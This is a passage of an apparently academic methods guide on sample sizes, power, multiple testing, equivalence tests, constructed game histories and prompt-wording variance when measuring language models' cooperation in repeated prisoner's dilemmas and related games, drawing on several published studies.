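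Ordinary play visits some states far more often than others. In 400 episodes against tit-for-tat, the invented model would visit CC about 3,470 times and CD about 20 times. Its true drop is 79 points (from 0.99 in CC to 0.2 in CD), and the 95% margin of error would be roughly 18 points either way. Almost all of that error comes from CD, so extra visits to CC would barely help. When CC visits are this plentiful, the ten-point requirements become about 197 CD visits for the contrast within one model and 393 per model for the comparison of contrasts. Getting 393 CD visits would take about 7,860 episodes with each model.

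Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measure this drop from CC to CD in *SODE*, a framework for evaluating language models in social dilemmas. They had five open models play fifty 30-round episodes against each of four scripted opponents, two generous and two extortionate. The drop was 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, 0.47 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 0.14 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.09 for Olmo 3 7B and −0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, which cooperated more after being exploited. The researchers report these figures without uncertainty intervals or the number of visits to each state.

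The gap between Qwen and Llama is large enough to establish with a modest number of visits. Establishing the order of Gemma and Olmo would take many more, because their drops differ by only 0.05. If all the rates were near 50%, detecting that difference would take about 3,140 visits in each of the four cells, or 6,280 per model. The design gives each model 5,800 visits across all four states. Rates closer to 0 or 1 would require fewer visits, but the rates can't be determined from the drops alone.

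The drop also reflects different histories of play, because the opponents behave differently. The generous ones open with cooperation and never defect against a model that keeps cooperating, while the extortionate ones always open with defection. A model that starts by cooperating therefore visits CC mainly against generous opponents and reaches CD immediately against extortionate ones.

A comparison of contrasts must also use the same models on both sides. Jung and colleagues tested whether reminding models about the total score over the whole game made them more reciprocal. In their summary, the average drop after exploitation for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, is 0.49 without the reminder and 0.91 with it. But the 0.49 is the average of three models, and the 0.91 is from Qwen alone, whose drop without the reminder was already 0.93. Similarly, the summary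 figure for the other models goes from −0.07 to −0.18, but Llama, the only one of them to receive the reminder, went from −0.28 to −0.18. The reminder may still have had an effect, since Qwen's gap in cooperation between generous and extortionate opponents rose from 0.53 to 0.80, but the drop after exploitation is not evidence of one.

Another common mistake is to conclude that two models differ because only one has a significant contrast. Suppose each cell has 40 visits. Model A's cooperation falls from 80% to 50%, which is significant, and model B's falls from 75% to 60%, which is not. A's drop is 15 points larger than B's, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −13 to +43 points, so the data do not show that A responds more strongly than B.

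### What low power does to significant results

A study with too few visits usually misses a real difference, and when it does find one, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong. For example, if two models have true cooperation rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and each has 20 visits, the standard error of the difference is √((0.24 + 0.25)/20), or about 16 points. A significant result requires an observed gap of about 1.96 times that, or 31 points. Because the true gap is only 10 points, the study has about 10% power, and any significant result must overstate the size of the difference by a factor of at least about three. The average significant result is a gap of 38 points. About one in twenty significant results has the wrong sign, so the less cooperative model appears more cooperative.

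*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors. The next table gives both errors for true rates of 0.6 and 0.5.

| Visits per model | Power | Average exaggeration if significant | Wrong sign if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 3.8 times | 5% |
| 50 | 17% | 2.5 times | 0.9% |
| 100 | 30% | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 200 | 52% | 1.4 times | below 0.01% |
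| 385 | 80% | 1.1 times | practically none |

Under the normal approximation, these errors depend only on power, so they are much the same in other fields at the same power. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) also finds that wrong signs become negligible above about 30% power, while the average exaggeration can still reach 1.4 times at 50%. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), which concerns clinical trials, puts the exaggeration at 2.9 times when power is 13%. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recounts Gelman and Carlin's example, in which power was 6%, the average exaggeration was 9.7 times, and the share of wrong signs was 24%.

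The same guide describes how an exaggerated result can spoil the next study, and this can happen with games too. A researcher who observes the average 38-point gap and puts it into the sample-size formula will conclude that about 23 visits per model are enough, but the true ten-point gap needs 385. With 23 visits, the follow-up has about 11% power, so it will probably find no significant difference. The first result will then seem to have failed to replicate, when it was mostly an inflated estimate.

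For this reason, a power calculation should start from a difference that is plausible on other grounds, or from the smallest one that would change the conclusion. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) requires a theoretically plausible effect size even when researchers do the calculation after collecting the data. For designs more complicated than a comparison of two independent rates, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which covers comparisons of language models, estimates power and both kinds of error by simulation. The researcher assumes a true difference, generates many artificial datasets, tests each one, and records how large the significant estimates are and how often they have the wrong sign.

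Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use them directly, because he does not want to summarise evidence by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the original article recommended them both before and after data collection. The arithmetic is not in dispute, and the exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. In keeping with Gelman's reason, a study can avoid it by reporting the estimate and interval for every state it set out to measure, whether significant or not, and its estimates will then be noisy but not systematically too large.

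### Testing many states

Testing more states makes a false positive more likely. If two models behave identically and a researcher compares them in all four states at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. If each state covers the previous two rounds instead of one, there are sixteen states and the probability is 56%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four states, each test uses a 1.25% level, which raises the required number of visits by about 42%. Distinguishing 0.6 from 0.5 then takes 547 visits per model in each state instead of 385. With sixteen states, each state needs about 84% more visits than it would for a single test, and each receives a smaller share of the play.

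Holm's procedure gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next smallest with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no true difference. For comparisons among several models, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's, when there are fewer than 30 observations. With 30 or more, he prefers the Romano-Wolf resampling method, but advises against it if any group has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. This exception will often apply to games, because a model may cooperate only two or three times in a hundred visits to DD.

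Choosing the test in advance requires fewer visits. If the question is whether a model has a utilitarian objective, theory identifies CD and DD as the informative states, and a researcher who commits to testing CD alone needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing the most striking state after seeing the results is much worse, because the states with the fewest visits tend to produce the most extreme rates. For example, a model that cooperates half the time will appear to cooperate always or never in half of all samples of two visits.

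### Showing that two models are alike

Failing to find a significant difference does not show that two models behave alike. With 20 visits each and true rates of 0.6 and 0.5, about 90% of studies would find no significant difference.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from another game, in which players took the role of an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while a computer opponent decides whether to inspect. GPT-5's earnings "did not significantly differ from humans", even before a correction for seven comparisons. But the estimated difference was −0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to 0.05, so GPT-5 could have matched people or earned over half a standard deviation less.

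An equivalence test can support a claim that two quantities are similar. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference small enough to ignore, and then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out a true difference of −Δ or lower, and the other tests whether they rule out +Δ or higher. The researcher can conclude that the difference lies within the margin only if the data rule out both. Equivalently, the 90% interval, d̂ ± 1.645 × SE, must lie entirely between −Δ and +Δ, where d̂ is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on its own side.

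The 90% interval for Sohail and colleagues' result runs from roughly −0.52 to 0, so the result would narrowly fail a test with even a generous margin of half a standard deviation.

Suppose two models cooperate on 50% and 52% of 100 visits each to CD, and the equivalence margin is ten points. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +14 points, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. With the same rates and 500 visits each, the interval narrows to about −3 to +7 points, and the models are equivalent within the margin.

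If the two models truly share the same rate p, the number of visits each needs for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

At a rate of 50% and a margin of ten points, this gives about 429 visits per model, or 8,580 episodes at 0.05 visits per episode. A five-point margin takes about 1,713 visits per model. With 20 visits per model, even two models that both cooperated exactly half the time could be shown to be equivalent only within a margin of about 26 points. Under that margin, a model that retaliates on half its visits would count as equivalent to one that retaliates on three quarters of them.

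## Putting the model in a rare state with a constructed history

An experimenter can write a record of earlier rounds that ends in a rare state and ask the model for its next move, instead of waiting for play to reach that state. To measure the response to CD, for example, the experimenter writes a history in which the model cooperated and its opponent defected in the last round, then sends it with the rules in as many separate conversations as the sample requires. Collecting 100 responses to CD this way takes 100 queries, whereas the invented model would have to make about 20,000 decisions in ten-round games against tit-for-tat to reach CD 100 times.

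Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Their prompt called the moves L and R, listed the payoffs, stated what both players had chosen in the previous round, and asked for a single letter. They queried each model 50 times per state. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | CC | CD | DC | DD |
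|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

The models differ only in the last three columns, and ordinary play would have left those columns empty. When Pal and colleagues paired the same models for ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, except that GPT-5 defected in the last round when the prompt gave the game's exact length. Two sets of fifteen games produced 540 visits to CC and none to any other state.

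### Three premises

To treat these rates as evidence about play, one has to accept three premises:

1. The model's choice depends only on the text it receives and the sampling settings.
2. The constructed text matches text that play would produce.
3. The rate under that text is the one the claim is about.

If the first two conditions hold exactly, a constructed query is the same experiment as a natural visit, because the model receives the same input in both cases.

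Researchers can usually assume that the model's action depends only on the text of its prompt, because most of these studies build a new prompt for each round and keep the model's parameters fixed. The assumption fails if the model keeps notes outside the prompt or continues to learn between rounds, as the simple programs in the 2023 moral-rewards experiments did. In the games with communication in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, players see each other's messages, so a constructed history would need believable messages as well as moves.

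### Does the constructed text match real play?

The amount of history in the prompt can matter as much as the most recent round. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2 played against an opponent that always defected. When the prompt showed only the ten most recent rounds, the model ended up defecting permanently. When it showed the whole game, the model gradually returned to full cooperation after about fifty rounds. The length of the history did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 behaved. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports the opposite of Llama 2's pattern, with longer recall reducing cooperative intent. The prompt in that paper also gives the current round number, so anyone who reuses its format with a three-round history must decide whether those are rounds 1 to 3 or rounds 37 to 39.

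Even a small change of this kind can alter the result. Pal and colleagues ran a second version with the same outcome, but the prompt placed it in the first round of the game instead of "the previous round". They say the results coincide with the original ones, but Gemini's cooperation after DD fell from 21 in 50 to 4 in 50.

A history can also contain moves that the model would never have made. Pal and colleagues tried all sixteen two-round histories and found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that defected after mutual cooperation if its opponent had exploited it one round earlier. To reach that position in a real game, Claude would have to cooperate right after being exploited, which it never did under the neutral wording. The finding therefore describes what Claude would do if an error had replaced one of its moves. Claude's one-round answers were unanimous in every state, so eight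 of the sixteen two-round histories contain a second move that it never chose in that state.

A constructed history may lack the model's earlier reasoning, depending on the design. Chaipat and colleagues carry forward only a record of the last ten rounds, so a constructed record leaves nothing out. But if a conversation keeps the model's earlier explanations, the experimenter must either omit them or invent some, and invented explanations may not sound like the model's own.

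Models can sometimes tell that they didn't write the earlier answers attributed to them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' earlier answers to harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games. When asked whether inserted text that contradicted its usual preference was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 said it was not in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the insertion method. It never said this about its real answers. Style was a major cue, and Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when another model had rephrased it. Hidden formatting tags added by one software tool also changed the results.

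The condition closest to a game history used a complete fabricated answer from an earlier turn. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference even though it identified the fabricated answer as its own. Wang and colleagues cannot tell whether the model reversed because it recognized the fabrication without reporting it or because its preference was strong. Either way, a lack of objection is weak evidence that the history had its intended effect, especially since most models almost never objected to replaced text unless asked.

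For a model that usually cooperates, CD is the safest of the three rare states to construct, because the history shows the model cooperating as it normally would and only the opponent's move is unusual. A history ending in DC or DD attributes a defection to the model. If the model tends to return to its usual behaviour, its measured cooperation rate in those states will probably be too high.

The risk is also lower if the history appears as a report in the experimenter's message, as in Pal and colleagues' prompt, because the model has no fabricated answer to recognise. The prompt may still look like a test, but so does an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If games the model actually plays use the same report format, a constructed history gives it no additional clue unless the contents are implausible.

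### Is it the right rate?

Even with a perfectly matched prompt, researchers can measure something other than what they want to know. An earlier study estimated the four cooperation rates from games in which models saw up to twenty past rounds. Pal and colleagues call those estimates cumulative statistics, as distinct from the strategy a model follows when it sees one round. Likewise, a rate from one-round prompts does not estimate how a model behaves when it sees the full record of a game.

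Such a rate may not hold under a slightly different prompt. Llama cooperated on 13 of 50 queries after CD and 28 of 50 after DD. When Pal and colleagues added one line saying that the game would end after each round with probability 1%, both counts fell to zero. Llama therefore appeared to forgive exploitation only under the original prompt, although both prompts describe a long game.

The right history to construct depends on the claim. A researcher asking whether a model would retaliate against an unprovoked betrayal needs histories that contain one, however rare they are in practice. Predicting how often the model will retaliate when deployed requires the mixture of histories that deployment will produce.

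### What experiments with people suggest

Experimental economists have long faced a similar choice. Under the strategy method, people state in advance what they would do in every situation that might arise. Under the direct-response method, they respond after seeing what the other player does. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game with 66 pairs in which only five first movers passed the decision to their partner. The strategy method gave 66 observations of the partner's choice, while direct response would have given five.

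A survey of 29 studies compared the strategy method, in which people decide in advance how to respond to each possible move, with having them respond to a move they have seen. Sixteen studies found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. Punishment was the main exception. All five studies that measured it, including some on the rejection of unfair offers, found less of it under the strategy method. In one study, when an unfavourable move followed a deceptive message, people punished it 28% of the time if they decided in advance and 56% of the time if they had seen it happen.

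*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), a much larger experiment with over 8,000 participants, did not find that pattern. People rejected unfair offers about equally often under both methods, and they rewarded cooperation equally often in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. They rewarded defection less often under the strategy method, which the study interprets as a reduction in mistakes. The evidence on punishment is therefore less one-sided than the 2011 survey suggests.

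All of this evidence comes from people and from a slightly different procedure, whereas a constructed history tells the model that something has happened when it has not. Brandts and Charness mention this as a separate approach, which experimental economics forbids because it deceives participants. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, warn that the strategy method can bias answers when a decision in one situation affects how a person values the outcome in another. This problem does not arise when the model sees only one situation per conversation.

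Asking a language model for a complete plan is the closest equivalent of the strategy method. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had two models write strategies in ordinary language, which ChatGPT-4o then turned into programs. A researcher can check such a program's response to any history without playing a game. But the program reflects how ChatGPT-4o coded the plan, and a model choosing move by move may not follow the plan it would have written.

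### Enumerating every state, and the trouble with majority votes

When a game has few enough states, an experimenter can construct all of them. This soon becomes impractical as histories get longer. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, has over a million possible ten-round histories.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used enumeration to study broken promises. In its six single-round games, each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. The researchers wrote all the announcements, including the model's own, and covered every combination that differed strategically. Because the players are interchangeable, five players with six possible actions each need 252 combinations instead of 7,776. There were 1,347 combinations in all across three group sizes. Nine models broke the assigned promise in 56.6% of scenarios on average.

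Shi and colleagues expect that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own as well, but the enumeration gives a reason to doubt this. In their public-goods game, players choose how many of their five tokens to contribute, and contributing none always pays best. A player that always contributes nothing will break five of the six promises it could be assigned, or 83%, which is the rate reported for GPT-5 at every group size. If that player chose its own announcement, it could announce zero and keep its promise every time. The 83% is good evidence that GPT-5 ignores an assigned promise when breaking it pays more, but it does not show how often GPT-5 would break a promise of its own.

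The study also summarises each scenario in a way that can distort rates. It samples the model five times at temperature 1 and records only the most common action. With two possible actions, an action that the model chooses with probability p wins the vote with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.6, this is 0.683, so an action chosen 60% of the time wins about 68% of votes.

| True rate | Share of five-sample votes won |
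|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.1% |

The vote pushes every rate except 50% towards the nearer extreme. The invented model forgives 20% of defections after CD, but by majority vote it would appear to forgive only 6%. The vote also changes differences between models. A gap between 40% and 60% almost doubles, from 20 points to 37, while a gap between 10% and 20% shrinks from 10 points to 5. Larger votes distort the rates more. With 25 samples, an action chosen 60% of the time would win about 85% of the votes.

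The effect of voting on the published figures depends on how often the samples disagreed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, all five agreed in 93% of scenarios, so voting could have changed little. They agreed in only 45% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 22% for Qwen3-30B. Ties add another bias in games with six actions, because Shi and colleagues break them by choosing the smallest number. In the public-goods game, that is the least generous of the tied choices.

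A vote is a sensible way to find a model's most common action. To estimate how often the model takes a given action, the researcher should use the share of all samples that contain that action, which is correct on average and requires no extra queries.

### Designs between play and construction

Several designs reach rare states in few decisions while letting the model generate most of the history. The table shows roughly how many decisions the invented model must make to visit CD 100 times. The first three designs use ten-round games, and the scripted opponent cooperates for four rounds and then defects.

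| Design | Decisions for 100 visits to CD | Model's moves that it did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play against tit-for-tat | 20,000 | none |
| Tit-for-tat with 10% of its moves flipped | 1,100 | none |
| Random starting state, then tit-for-tat | 930 | one, in the starting state |
| Scripted defection in round five | 625 | none |
| Saved games with the opponent's last move changed | 100, plus the original games | none |
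| Constructed history | 100 | all |

With random starting states, which Tennant and colleagues used in training, the experimenter has to invent only one round. If each of the four states is equally likely at the start, the hypothetical model visits CD about 0.97 times per episode, and about three quarters of those visits result from its own play.

Randomly flipping the model's moves gives it a record of choices it did not make, as a constructed history does. Flipping only the opponent's moves avoids this. Telling the model that errors can happen can also change how it plays. In an experiment by Akata and colleagues, described by Pal and colleagues, GPT-4 refused to cooperate again after a single defection, but became willing to when the prompt said that the opponent could make mistakes.

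Scripted opponents can produce a chosen state almost at will. Affonso's set of thirteen includes "suspicious tit-for-tat", which defects in the first round, so any model that opens with cooperation visits CD in the second. To study betrayal after a period of trust, the experimenter can delay the defection. If the opponent cooperates for four rounds and defects in the fifth, the invented model reaches CD in the sixth round in 96% of episodes. The model itself makes every move in its history, and the method uses about a thirtieth of the resources of ordinary play.

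Branching starts from a game that has already been played. The experimenter saves the record up to the point of interest and queries the model from it many times, each in a fresh conversation. If the game never reached the desired state, the experimenter can change just the opponent's last move. Making this change in Pal and colleagues' peaceful games, for instance, would produce histories of long cooperation ending in a sudden defection. Because tit-for-tat never defects unprovoked, the altered record is better for studying responses to betrayal than play against tit-for-tat. A hundred queries from one saved game measure the model's response to that history very well but provide little information about its response to other histories.

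### Reweighting and checking against natural visits

If the claim concerns ordinary play, researchers can reweight the results from constructed histories to match it. They first divide the histories that end in CD into types, such as those with one defection and those with several in a row. If r_h is the cooperation rate measured for type h, and w_h is the share of natural CD visits of that type, then the cooperation rate in ordinary play is the weighted average Σ w_h r_h.

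The model in the earlier example cooperates 80% of the time after a single defection and 10% after two or more. An experimenter who wrote equal numbers of both histories would measure a cooperation rate of 45%. In natural play, single defections made up 92% of CD visits against the mostly cooperative opponent and 40% against the hostile one. Weighting the two cooperation rates by these shares recovers the correct overall rates of 75% and 38%.

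The weights have to come from real games, but estimating them takes fewer visits than estimating the rate directly. With twenty independent natural visits against the mostly cooperative opponent, the direct estimate of the 75% rate has a standard error of about 10 points. If the researcher uses those visits only for the weights and adds 100 constructed queries of each type, the standard error falls to about 5.5 points. This gain depends on the rates from the constructed queries being right and on the types capturing whatever the model responds to. Reweighting also can't account for a type of history that occurs in play but is missing from the constructed set.

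A small sample of natural visits can reveal large errors in the constructed rates. Suppose the model cooperates after CD in 20% of constructed queries, with enough queries that sampling error is negligible, and the researcher then observes twenty natural visits with the same mixture of histories. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the model cooperates on none of the visits or on nine or more. This test would detect a true natural rate of 50% about three quarters of the time but a true rate of 30% only 11% of the time, so a nonsignificant result would not show that the constructed and natural rates are close.

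Pal and colleagues' games allow such a check only for CC. Four of the five models cooperated at every natural visit, as they had in all 50 constructed queries. GPT-5 did the same when the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds. When the prompt gave the exact length, GPT-5 defected in the last round, which lowered its cooperation rate at natural visits to 89%. The constructed prompt could not show this drop because it had no last round.

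## What extra samples, wordings, temperatures and training runs add

By constructing the game history, an experimenter can easily collect 1,000 replies to a single prompt that puts the model in a rare state. If the model defects in half of them, the 95% interval for its defection rate extends only about three percentage points either way. But that interval applies only to one model, one wording and one temperature. The rate might be 90% with a different wording of the same situation, or 20% for another model from the same training procedure. The experimenter could not detect either difference by collecting more replies to the original prompt.

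### The claim determines what to repeat

"The model retaliates after CD" can mean several things, and each requires the experimenter to repeat something different.

| Claim | Target quantity | What the study must sample |
|---|---|---|
| The model retaliates when it gets this prompt | The rate under one prompt | Replies |
| The model retaliates however one describes the game | The average rate over all reasonable wordings | Wordings, and replies to each |
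| This training method produces models that retaliate | The average rate over training runs and wordings | Training runs, wordings, and replies to each |

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate second-language learners' answers, describes the same choice using generalizability theory, which studies how far a score from one set of conditions extends to others. A factor such as wording is fixed if the claim covers only the wordings in the study, and random if those wordings stand in for a larger set. For a random factor, the researcher must decide what the larger set contains, and the tutorial calls this "a substantive decision, not a technical one". In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a prompt that calls defection "exploiting" could be treated as another wording of the same game or as a different moral situation. Including such prompts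 changes the average that the study is trying to estimate.

### What repeated replies to one wording are worth

Suppose the target covers all reasonable wordings, and a study draws W of them at random and collects m replies to each. Let p be the model's average cooperation rate over all reasonable wordings, and σ² the variance of the rate from one wording to another. One reply to a randomly chosen wording is cooperative with probability p, so its total variance is p(1 − p). The intraclass correlation r is the share of this variance that lies between wordings:

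r = σ² / [p(1 − p)]

If r is 0, the wording makes no difference. If r is 1, the model always gives the same answer to a given wording, and its answers vary only between wordings.

The average of m replies to one wording has two sources of error. The wording may be untypical, which contributes σ², and the replies vary by chance, which contributes [p(1 − p) − σ²]/m. Averaging over W wordings divides both by W. Replacing σ² with r × p(1 − p) and collecting terms gives

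variance of the estimate = [p(1 − p)/(Wm)] × [1 + (m − 1)r]

With n independent replies, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The study's Wm replies therefore carry as much information as

effective sample size = Wm / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. As m grows, this approaches a ceiling of W/r. The table shows the effective sample size for 12 wordings.

| r | 1 reply each | 10 each | 40 each | 400 each | Ceiling |
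|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12 | 102 | 270 | 535 | 600 |
| 0.08 | 12 | 70 | 117 | 146 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 37 | 45 | 48 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the correlation between replies to the same wording is r = 0.25, going from 40 to 400 replies for each of 12 wordings adds 4,320 replies but improves the estimate only about as much as three more independent replies would. Doubling the number of wordings, with the same number of replies to each, doubles the effective sample size at any value of r.

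In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention particular people in their answers, each of 120 prompts received 20 answers, and the correlation r between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. The 2,400 answers therefore carried as much information as 407 independent ones, and unlimited repetition of the same prompts would have raised that number only to 465.

In other tasks, repeats add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times. Across models and prompts, r ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Twenty judgements would have raised the 1.81 only to 1.89.

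The value of r also varies between models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models each answered ten times as each of 340 survey respondents. The correlation among repeated answers was 0.60 to 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini, but 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Repeated answers vary somewhat more in open-ended writing. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models proposed uses for a plastic bottle, and variation among repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 11% to 34% of the total.

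### Foster's twelve wordings

The most useful data on wordings in games come from a different game, matching pennies. Each player picks one of two actions, and Row wins more if the choices match, while Column wins more if they differ. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play this game with Row's prize for matching on "Top" multiplied by k = 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, Row still plays Top half the time at every k, because Row's mix has to keep Column indifferent between its two actions and Column's prizes haven't changed. Column should play "Left" with probability 1/k.

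Each model saw every version of the game in 12 wordings. Foster used three pairs of letters as names for the actions, assigned each pair both ways round, and listed the actions in both orders. Three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) gave 40 valid replies per wording, each in a fresh conversation. Three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) gave ten, to limit costs. Foster pooled three prize levels, giving 1,440 replies per multiplier and role for each open-weight model and 360 for each commercial one.

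When they reasoned before answering, all six models responded to their own prize, contrary to the equilibrium. At k = 8, they chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% of people who did so in an earlier experiment. As Column at k = 8, Gemini never chose Left and Nemotron chose it 47% of the time, with the other models in between. The equilibrium rate is 12.5%.

The models rarely varied their answers to a prompt in the way a mixed strategy requires. As Row at k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4 saw 72 prompt versions (12 wordings, two multipliers and three prize levels). It chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of them. In a separate task, Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 with reasoning picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies. With a random-number tool, every model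 came close to the stated probabilities. In the game, however, Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7% of its decisions at k = 4 and k = 8.

A language model could plan to forgive one defection in five but then retaliate every time under most wordings of the prompt. If its forgiveness rate pooled across wordings were 20%, that might be because it always forgives under the few remaining wordings. Testing more wordings would then improve the estimate much more than sampling extra replies to the same ones, which would add almost nothing.

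However, unanimous replies do not always mean a high r. Gemma 4 chose Top in nearly every reply under all 12 wordings, so there was hardly any variation between wordings either. The remaining uncertainty is about wordings that Foster did not try. If 12 randomly chosen wordings all give the same answer, the 95% upper limit on the share of wordings that would give the other answer is 26%, whether each wording was sampled 40 times or once.

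### Checking the 88% power

Foster states that 1,440 replies give about 88% power to detect a five-percentage-point departure from 50%, after a correction for testing six game conditions. That figure follows from treating all the replies as independent. The standard error is √(0.25/1,440), or 1.32 points. A Bonferroni correction for six tests raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.64 standard errors, so a departure must be at least 3.48 points to be significant. If the true rate is 55%, the observed rate will exceed 53.48% in about 88% of studies. The same calculation gives only 23% power for the 360 replies from each commercial model, although most of the departures Foster found for those models were far larger than five points.

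Treating the replies as independent is correct, and slightly cautious, if the goal is to estimate the average over these 12 wordings. Each wording contributes the same number of replies, so the mix of wordings is fixed and the only error comes from chance variation within each wording. This error is never larger than the independence formula implies.

When Gemma 4 answered immediately as Row, with k = 4 and a base prize of $100, it chose Top in every reply when the prompt listed Top first and in none when the prompt listed it second. The pooled rate over 480 replies was exactly 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the target is the rate for one order or the average over both.

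| Target | Standard error of the 50% |
|---|---|
| These 12 wordings | 0 |
| 480 replies, treated as independent | 2.3 points |
| Wordings drawn at random, with either order | 14 points |

The pooled rate matches the equilibrium rate of 50%, but no individual wording produced a rate close to it. Foster's balanced design showed that order was the cause. Now that researchers know order matters, they can keep balancing it to remove it as a source of error in later studies. Drawing wordings at random helps account for influences that nobody has identified.

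Qwen3.8's immediate answers in the same game were less extreme. Its rate of choosing Top ranged from 45% to 92.5% across the wordings, and r was about 0.08. If the wordings had the same effects at all three prize levels, the 1,440 replies would give only as much information about new wordings as about 137 independent replies, and the power to detect a five-point departure would fall from 88% to about 7%. Foster's tests of how behaviour changes with k do allow for this clustering by grouping replies by wording and using a resampling method suited to as few as 12 groups.

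Reasoning before answering sometimes removed the effect of wording. With reasoning, Gemma 4 as Column at k = 4 chose Left in 10% to 27.5% of its replies to each wording, a range that chance alone would explain, so the estimate of r is zero. Estimates of r for Gemma 4 therefore ranged from 0 to 1, depending on its role and whether it reasoned first.

### Using the same wordings on both sides of a comparison

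Wording affects comparisons between models less than it affects estimates of each model's rate. If one wording makes every model ten points more cooperative, it distorts each model's rate but cancels out of the difference between two models that both saw it. *Who Gets Named* gave all its models the same prompts and compared them within each prompt. Widening the intervals to allow for similar answers within a prompt would therefore have been a correction in the wrong direction.

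The same applies to a contrast between CC and CD. If an experimenter uses the same wordings for both states, any effect a wording has on cooperation equally in both cancels out. Effects that differ between states or between models remain, and can be large.

### When a persona's format moves cooperation by 76 points

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, by Ye, Cao and colleagues, measured such effects in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt told each player that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, a bulleted list and a table, without changing its meaning. They ran 30 games in each condition at temperature 0.3 and treated each game as one observation.

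When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bulleted persona than with the prose one. The largest gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-v3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds had a much smaller effect, and most of the shifts in GPT-5.2's cooperation were below ten points.

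Thirty games per condition are enough to establish a 76-point gap between two particular prompts, but they provide very little information about GPT-5.2's average cooperation over all reasonable formats. The prose and bulleted conditions together contain 1,200 moves but only two formats. Treating these as a random sample of formats gives their average a standard error of 38 points. With only two groups, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either way, so it would cover every possible rate. Playing 3,000 games per condition instead of 30 would leave that interval almost unchanged.

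The DeepSeek result doesn't show that format is harmless for other models, or that DeepSeek would be as stable under other wording changes. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend checking several model families before making claims about language models in general.

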